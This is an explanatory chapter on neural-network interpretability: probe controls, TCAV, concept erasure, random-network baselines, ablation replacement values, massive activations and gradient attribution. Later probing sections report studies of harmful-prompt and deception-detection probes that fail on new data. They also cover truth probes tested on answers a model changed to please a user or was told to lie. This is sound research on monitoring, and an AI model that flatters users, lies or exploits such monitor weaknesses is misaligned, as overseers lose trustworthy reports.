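A word's representation usually identifies the word, so a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "cat" is a noun. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task of predicting these random tags.

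Suppose one probe scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on random tags, while another scores 92 and 60. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, so it might have memorised most of its answers. The second has a selectivity of 32 points and is better evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

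| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 nodes | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 nodes | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the probe's hidden layer raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random nodes during training, did not reliably raise it. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second, where selectivity was 31.4. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may arise because it makes words easier to identify.

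*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its method, which uses a prompt to give the model the probing task, reached 74.48 per cent on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The objection is reasonable because the random tags depend on word identity, which the representation encodes. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same representation.

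A control task should also preserve any shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. The score, AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, which position alone cannot explain.

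### Combining a direction with the output's sensitivity

Even a selective probe shows only that a factor is present. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe's direction with a measure of how the output responds to it. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", they train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on striped pictures from its activations on random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, has length 1 and points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the striped examples. The sensitivity for a zebra photograph x is

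S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) is the layer's representation, h turns it into the network's score for "zebra", and ∇h lists how fast that score changes as each activation rises. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), their dot product S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

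Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures each time. They reject the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test eliminated a "dotted" vector that had scored highly for zebras. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version of the test that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures.

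Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a problem where they could check the answer. They trained networks on photographs with printed captions, some of which were wrong, then removed the captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. For taxis, every network relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this result. People who looked at maps of the most influential pixels identified the more important cue only 52 per cent of the time.

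The TCAV score counts a sensitivity of 0.001 as much as one of 10, so it does not measure the size of an effect. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that this yes-or-no count can also make the score vary widely. The vector may capture something that merely accompanies the concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

### Removing the factor

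A more direct test of use is to erase the factor from the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a method of concept erasure known as iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it uses, and train another probe on what remains. They stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

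h′ = h − (w · h)w.

If h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ and w is zero, so that probe gets no information from h′.

Deleting any direction could harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. They worked on the final representations of BERT. When the input included the words to be identified, BERT identified about 94 per cent of them correctly.

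| Factor | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Part of speech clearly mattered. When Elazar and colleagues restored the part-of-speech labels and retrained the output step, accuracy rose to 97.3 per cent, so losing those labels was enough to explain the damage. Phrase boundaries did not matter at this point in the model, even though a probe could detect them. BERT may have used them in an earlier layer. Across the six factors tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from deletion.

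The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations at random was enough to destroy most of its accuracy. This kind of erasure also removes only what linear probes can find, and it can remove correlated factors too.

Experiments on single nodes and groups have given inconsistent results too. In one earlier study, ablating a neuron highly selective for sentiment barely affected performance. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, looked for a pattern in four image classifiers. For each class, they divided a layer's nodes into 16 equal-sized groups by how strongly the nodes favoured the class and how active they were overall. They trained a probe on each group, then zeroed the group's activations and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

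Probes did well on nodes that responded more to the class than to others, and also on nodes that responded less to it. But ablating the less responsive nodes did not affect recognition of the class. Ablating nodes that were both selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, this lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes. In two of the networks, other groups of nodes mattered as well. The nodes that work well for a probe therefore overlap with those that matter to the network's performance, but probing is a poor substitute for ablation.

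### Plausible findings in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any structure that a method finds in it must come from the inputs, the architecture or the method itself. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers before any training.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, particularly at larger sizes. The scores did not capture that features in later layers were less tied to single tokens in the trained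 models, but mostly continued to respond to one token or a few in the random copies.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) collects similar results for attribution maps, circuits and causal methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of tests. With 200 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, about ten will look significant by chance.

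Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe is 80 per cent accurate on a trained network and at least that accurate on 2 of 20 random ones. Then p is 3/21, or 0.14, so the result is unremarkable. If the probe reaches 80 per cent on none of the 20, p is 1/21, or 0.048.

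They tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but not significantly better than the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than the random networks only at the middle layers. The earlier and later layers also contain this information, but much of it is already present in the embeddings, the model's initial vectors for each token.

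The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The researchers randomised the transformer blocks but kept the embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates, and the output of the random blocks still explained about 38 per cent. The trained model did better than the random versions by the final layers, so training had added some spatial structure. If the researchers had compared the trained model only with guessing, they would have attributed all the spatial information to its later layers.

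Random networks can't settle every dispute, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper problem. They want researchers to specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. For a linear probe, the question is which label each input has, the explanation must be a weighted sum, and the error is the share of wrong labels. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. Researchers could still choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, but readers could see that choice. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses.

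### Probes on new datasets

A probe may pass all these tests and still have learned something peculiar to its dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on prompts from the training datasets. For one probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 99.5 per cent to 29.0 per cent on harmful prompts from another collection, and was 86.0 per cent on new harmless prompts. Each new test set contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a misplaced threshold could explain part of the drop.

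In more convincing experiments, the researchers replaced the harmful content in prompts but kept the wording around it, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on the same model still classified about four-fifths of the edited prompts from one dataset as harmful. When the researchers also rephrased these prompts, it correctly classified 96 per cent as harmless. A simple classifier based on word counts was more than 95 per cent accurate on most of the original datasets, so the probes could have been accurate on those datasets without using anything beyond word frequencies.

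Some probes are less superficial. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on a test that deliberately puts alarming words in safe prompts. On a second test, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

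A probe can fail on new data even when the layer still holds the factor. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's output was reliable, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when the training and test data came from the same dataset. It scored 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets, and 0.26 to 0.35 under larger shifts between training and test data. The model's own probability for its answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57. New probes trained on each dataset still worked, so the information was present but its relation to the activations had changed.

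Probes can do worse on data unlike their training data. The proficiency probes of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan had an average agreement score of 0.587 on familiar collections of essays and 0.379 on collections held out of training. The probes' advantage over a classifier that used only essay, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Changing the type of probe may not help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on eight datasets with shifted inputs, such as text in another language. Probes on sparse autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

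Training a probe on more varied data can help it generalize. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes had AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on and transferred well between facts, logic, fiction and other types of truth. Their AUCs were only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to please a user and on a test where the model was asked to lie. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each of them, so a general direction exists. But pushing the model along that direction slightly reduced its performance, while pushing it along directions specific to one type of truth improved it. The model may therefore encode general truthfulness without using it to choose its answers.

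Another option is to restrict the probe to the relevant part of the representation. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had a language model pick out the principal components that seemed to represent deception in general. A probe restricted to those components closed 78 per cent of the gap to an idealised probe on one new dataset and 25 per cent on another. Some probes transfer without this step. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports that frozen probes for detecting when a model mixes up items in its prompt still outperformed the model's own confidence when tested with new vocabulary, new distracting text and a new amount of interference. This held in all six models tested, with an average advantage of 0.100.

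### Controls to ask for

Suppose researchers report that a linear probe detects sarcasm in one layer with 92 per cent accuracy, on a dataset where half the texts are sarcastic. These invented comparisons would change what the figure means:

| Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same procedure with shuffled labels | 51% |
| Classifier that sees only word counts | 78% |
| Best result on 20 random networks | 80% |
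| Original probe on a different dataset | 70% |
| New probe trained on the different dataset | 90% |

After the labels of individual texts are shuffled, a probe can learn nothing that applies to unseen texts, so its accuracy on them should be close to 50 per cent. A much higher figure would suggest an error such as duplicate texts in the training and test sets. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, each word keeps the same random tag, so a probe can learn the tags. A probe needs both checks if it could succeed by memorising words.

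The probe beats guessing by 42 points, but the random networks show that only 12 of those points go beyond what the inputs and architecture already provide. The word counts suggest where much of the remaining accuracy comes from. The original probe did poorly on the different dataset, so its direction isn't a general sarcasm detector, but the layer still holds the information because the new probe succeeded there.

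None of these comparisons tests whether the network uses information about sarcasm. To show that it does, the researchers would have to erase the probe's directions and find that a relevant behaviour, such as the choice of a reply, changes more than when they erase the same number of random directions.

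## Measuring importance by removing nodes

To measure a node's importance by ablation, researchers score the network on a dataset, replace the node's activation and score the network again on the same data. They don't retrain it in between, because a network can learn to manage without nodes that it currently relies on. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed about 80 per cent of the filters in the most important layers of an image classifier. With further training, they brought its performance back to within 4 percentage points of the original.

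### Choosing the replacement value

As with the ground-floor node in the first house network, a node's measured importance can depend on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a node has an activation of 5 on every input and an output weight of 2. Zero ablation lowers the output by 10, although the node carries no information about the input. Mean ablation changes nothing, because the node's mean activation is also 5. Together, these results show that the network needs only a constant 10 from this node.

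There are more options for a node whose activation varies. Resample ablation uses the node's activation on another, randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed searching for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M_a(x), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the full network's output for input x, M_a(x) is its output with the node fixed at a, and L is the loss between the two. Take a node whose activation is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the other half. Suppose the network outputs the amount by which this activation exceeds 4, or zero if it doesn't, so the normal outputs are 0 and 6. The four replacements give these results:

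| Replacement | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 18 |
| Mean (5) | 1 | 13 |
| Activation on a random input (0 or 10) | 0 or 6 | 18 |
| Fitted optimum (7) | 3 | 9 |

None of the four replacements contains any information about the current input, so they all delete the same information. Their results differ because of what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which a replacement can make the later layers respond as if the input were a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the fitted optimal constant. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from many constants, so it can't be less than the damage from the best one.

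They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage measured by the older methods therefore came from spoofing.

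The choice of replacement value also changes which parts of the model look important. As a benchmark, Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which replaces an activation with the one from a matching sentence that has different names. The rank correlation with this benchmark was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation is less likely to disrupt the later layers, but many tasks have no natural matching input. A matching input also shares most of its words with the original, so its activation may still carry useful information.

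The fitted optimum takes more computation than the other replacements. The procedure in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, stopping early if the loss on held-out data no longer improves. The constant is specific to the task, so researchers have to fit it again for each new task.

### Memorisation and class selectivity

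In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation to test whether networks that generalise well depend less on individual nodes. They studied a network with two hidden layers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They set activations to zero because replacing them with their mean did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks, the opposite of the result for GPT-2 small. One possible reason is that a node with a ReLU often outputs zero but may rarely output its mean value.

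Morcos and colleagues mainly used cumulative ablation. They removed nodes one by one in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed, so a network that relied on most of its nodes would lose accuracy early. They trained some of the networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. These networks lost accuracy on their training images sooner than networks trained on true labels, although networks with a larger share of random labels did not always lose accuracy sooner than those with a smaller share. The researchers had expected memorising to make networks more sensitive to ablation because it uses more of their capacity, which makes a random removal more likely to hit a node the network depends on.

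The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Of 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on the same data, the five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 more CIFAR-10 networks trained with different settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

Morcos and colleagues then tested whether nodes that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They defined a node's class selectivity as

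(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A node that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A node that responds to only one class scores 1.

Selectivity predicted importance poorly. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where more selective filters tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective filters did no more damage than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective nodes may be a misleading way to understand a network. But they tested only selectivity for whole classes. A node that detects fur would score low because many animals have fur, even though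 people could easily understand it.

### Damage to single classes

Removing a single node can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. When they removed a filter that responds to beds, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent. The overall change was small because a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

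For more than half of the filters in the fifth convolutional layer, removing that filter alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of that could be chance, because only the largest drop among 365 classes was counted for each filter, and each class had only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ablated random directions in the same layer, and found that removing single filters did damage that was more concentrated on particular classes than removing random directions did.

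They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that more selective filters tended to matter less for overall accuracy. However, removing a more selective filter also tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most. A simple classifier used a filter's selectivity for each class to predict which class would be damaged most by removing that filter. It was right in 38 per cent of cases in networks it had not been trained on, whereas guessing among the 365 classes would almost never be right.

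Zhou and colleagues also looked for the group of filters that each class depends on. They removed filters one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered that class's accuracy the most. Removing five filters this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen filters made almost no difference.

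### Comparing nodes within a layer

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, offered another explanation for the negative correlation, which is that it can come from pooling different layers. This invented example has two nodes in each of two layers:

| Node | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, node A | 0.1 | 6 points |
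| Layer 1, node B | 0.2 | 8 points |
| Layer 2, node C | 0.7 | 1 point |
| Layer 2, node D | 0.8 | 3 points |

In each layer, the more selective node is more important. But across all four nodes, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance is −0.6. This reversal when groups are combined is called Simpson's paradox.

In small fully connected networks, Amjad and colleagues found that neurons in early layers generally carried little information about the class, but later layers built on their general features. Neurons in later layers carried more, but many of them were redundant. When they ranked all the neurons in a network together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative neurons usually did the most harm.

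This doesn't fully settle the dispute. Morcos and colleagues had also looked at individual layers and found that most of the negative correlation came from the early ones, while later layers showed no relationship. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks with batch normalisation, so their explanation may not apply to the results from those convolutional networks.

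### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a selective node, but not whether the network had to develop selective nodes in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, an α of −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. Accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network even when selectivity was reduced to 0.12. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tried, and at an α of 5 accuracy was about 25 per cent.

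A network could satisfy the new term by moving its selectivity from single nodes to combinations of nodes, so Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations. These had become less selective too. The results show that image classifiers can do well with much less class selectivity than they normally develop. But a selective node in an ordinary network may still be important, because that network learned to use it.

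Later work suggests that selective nodes are most useful at the start of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues followed a 50-layer network as it learned ImageNet (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs in all but the last group of layers. Strongly discouraging selectivity in the earlier layers from the beginning lowered final accuracy, but doing so from the second epoch onwards had little effect.

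Ablation gave similar results. In the early and middle layers, removing selective nodes generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, although removing random nodes did more damage at every stage. In the last group of layers, removing selective nodes did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective nodes in the earlier layers of a trained network are mostly left over from a stage of training when they were useful.

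### Redundant nodes

Removing one node at a time can miss anything the network stores more than once. If the output is the larger of two activations that are always equal, removing either node changes nothing, so each has an importance of zero even though removing both destroys the output. Shapley values, which share credit among nodes, account for this by measuring each node's effect across many combinations of removals.

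A layer can contain many redundant neurons. In the 500-neuron fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons before the network could no longer classify images, even though 100 of the layer's neurons were enough for full accuracy. Removing any one neuron would therefore have revealed very little about what the layer does.

Training with dropout can also encourage redundancy, because a network with spare copies of information can still use it when random nodes are off. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the fraction of nodes removed reached about the fraction dropout had switched off during training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels.

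### Later layers that compensate

A network can also compensate for a removal without having an exact copy of the missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and recompute all later layers.

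For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They also found that some late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the top answer, and lower it less after an ablation.

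In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If a layer adds 2 points to the score of "baseball", ablating it would lower that score by only about 0.6 points. The relationship was closest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance in how later layers changed. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause of the compensation. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small effect from ablation doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

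Their experiments removed whole attention blocks or MLP blocks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They calculate it as

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected, and the correct token scored higher without the head. An average over many texts can therefore be a poor estimate of the effect of ablation in any one text.

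Some of this repair, possibly 30 per cent, comes from normalisation. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the final scores. Suppose a head contributes 1 to an answer's score and everything else contributes 4, and the model divides the total by 10, giving 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the residual stream so that the model divides by 9, the new score is 4/9, or 0.44. The score drops by 0.06 instead of the 0.10 it would have lost without the change in scale. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where that head mattered most, this rescaling increased the remaining contributions 91 per cent of the time under resample ablation and every time under zero ablation. The choice of replacement value therefore affects how much the network appears to compensate.

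Layers also counteract each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Part of the apparent repair after an ablation may therefore occur because the next layer no longer makes its usual correction. In that case, the model has no backup for the missing component, and the component's net contribution was smaller than its direct effect suggested.

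### A few activations that can ruin a language model

In some language models, removing a handful of activations destroys performance, even though they correspond to no concept. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an activation massive if its size is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. It reports up to four such activations in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, out of about 40,000 for a short text at a given layer. The largest was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. They always appeared in the same two positions of a token's vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break, whatever the text was about.

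The researchers changed these activations in the layer where they first appeared, then measured accuracy on five sets of questions and perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | too large to compute | 36.75% |
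| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of typical activations to zero did not hurt performance. The massive activations behave like the node that is always 5. The model depends on them, but they hardly vary with the input, so replacing them with a constant works just as well.

For this test, the mean has to come from only the tokens that have massive activations. If an activation is 2,500 on the first of 4,096 tokens and close to zero on the rest, its average over all the tokens is about 0.6. Replacing 2,500 with 0.6 would be almost the same as setting it to zero, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model's performance depends on the information the activation carries.

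The size of the damage depends heavily on the model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wide range of models, using separate means for the first token and for later ones. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
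| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

Replacing large activations with their means preserved performance in every model shown, but setting them to zero made some models collapse and barely affected others. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Researchers therefore need to test an activation's importance rather than infer it from its size.

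*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early MLP blocks that strongly amplify certain tokens. Normalisation then gives these tokens almost the same representation in every text, and many attention heads attend heavily to them. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

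Recent studies disagree about whether models need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they arise because the residual stream is used for too many things, by giving small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers. The massive activations reappeared in that channel, which suggests that they serve a function. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that the growth of massive activations during training closely tracks how well a model withstands small, deliberately harmful changes to its token embeddings. This is a correlation, so something else that changes during training could cause both.

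The strongest evidence that models can do without these activations comes from changing the training algorithm. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the usual algorithm, Adam, with one that doesn't favour individual nodes. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and the usual outliers did not appear. The collapse after zeroing shows how much a finished model relies on these activations, but a model trained differently may never develop them.

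## Estimating importance from gradients

Measuring every node's importance by ablation takes a separate run of the network for each node. Scoring GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons on 100 texts would take more than 30 million runs. Gradients give an estimate with far less computation. A node's gradient is the rate at which the output, or the loss, changes as the node's activation rises. Backpropagation, which is also used in training to adjust weights, computes these rates layer by layer from the output back to the input, so one backward pass gives every node's gradient for a particular input. A formula then turns each gradient into an attribution score, which is the part of the output or of a performance measure attributed to that node.

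### From relevance to the Taylor criterion

In 1989, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a node's relevance as the network's error without the node minus its error with it. To estimate this without removing anything, they imagined a gate α on each node's output:

o_j = f(Σ_i w_ji α_i o_i).

With α_i at 1, node i works normally, and with α_i at 0 it has no influence. If the error E changes at a constant rate as the gate closes, then

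relevance of i = E(α_i = 0) − E(α_i = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α_i.

By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α_i is the node's activation multiplied by its error gradient. For a node with an activation of 2 and an error gradient of −0.3, this product is −0.6. The node's estimated relevance is therefore 0.6, which means that removing it should raise the error by about 0.6.

Mozer and Smolensky tested this on a task where one input determined the answer and two others were only correlated with it. The connection weights from these inputs were 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, which makes all three look useful. Their estimated relevances were 0.46, −0.03 and 0.01. Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, so the estimate identified the right input but not the size of its effect.

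The estimate also depends on how researchers measure the error. In another task, one hidden node learned a general rule and a second learned a single exception to it. When Mozer and Smolensky used the plain difference between output and target, the average relevance was 1.49 for the rule node and 0.17 for the exception node. With squared error, the figures were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranks the exception node higher. The slope of a squared error shrinks as the output approaches its target. The network always learned the exception last, so the exception still had the largest error and dominated the estimate.

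A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the importance of individual weights. They used a Taylor series, which predicts the effect of a change from the error's slope, curvature and higher-order terms at the current point. At the end of training the error is near a minimum, so its slope with respect to each weight is close to zero. They therefore kept the curvature and dropped the slope, the higher-order terms and all interactions between weights. This gives weight u_k a saliency of

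s_k = ½ h_kk u_k²,

where h_kk is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. A weight of 0.5 with a second derivative of 8 has a saliency of 1. A weight of 2 with a second derivative of 0.1 has a saliency of only 0.2, although it is four times as large.

In a handwritten-digit network with 2,578 adjustable parameters, the saliencies predicted the rise in error well until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 parameters. After that, the interactions and higher-order terms mattered too much to ignore. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. Their method uses all the second derivatives, including those for pairs of weights.

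Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, went back to nodes and to the slope. If C is the loss and h is a node's activation, a straight-line estimate of the loss at h = 0 is

C(h = 0) ≈ C(h) − h × ∂C/∂h.

Subtracting C(h) and ignoring the sign gives the Taylor criterion:

|C(h = 0) − C(h)| ≈ |h × ∂C/∂h|.

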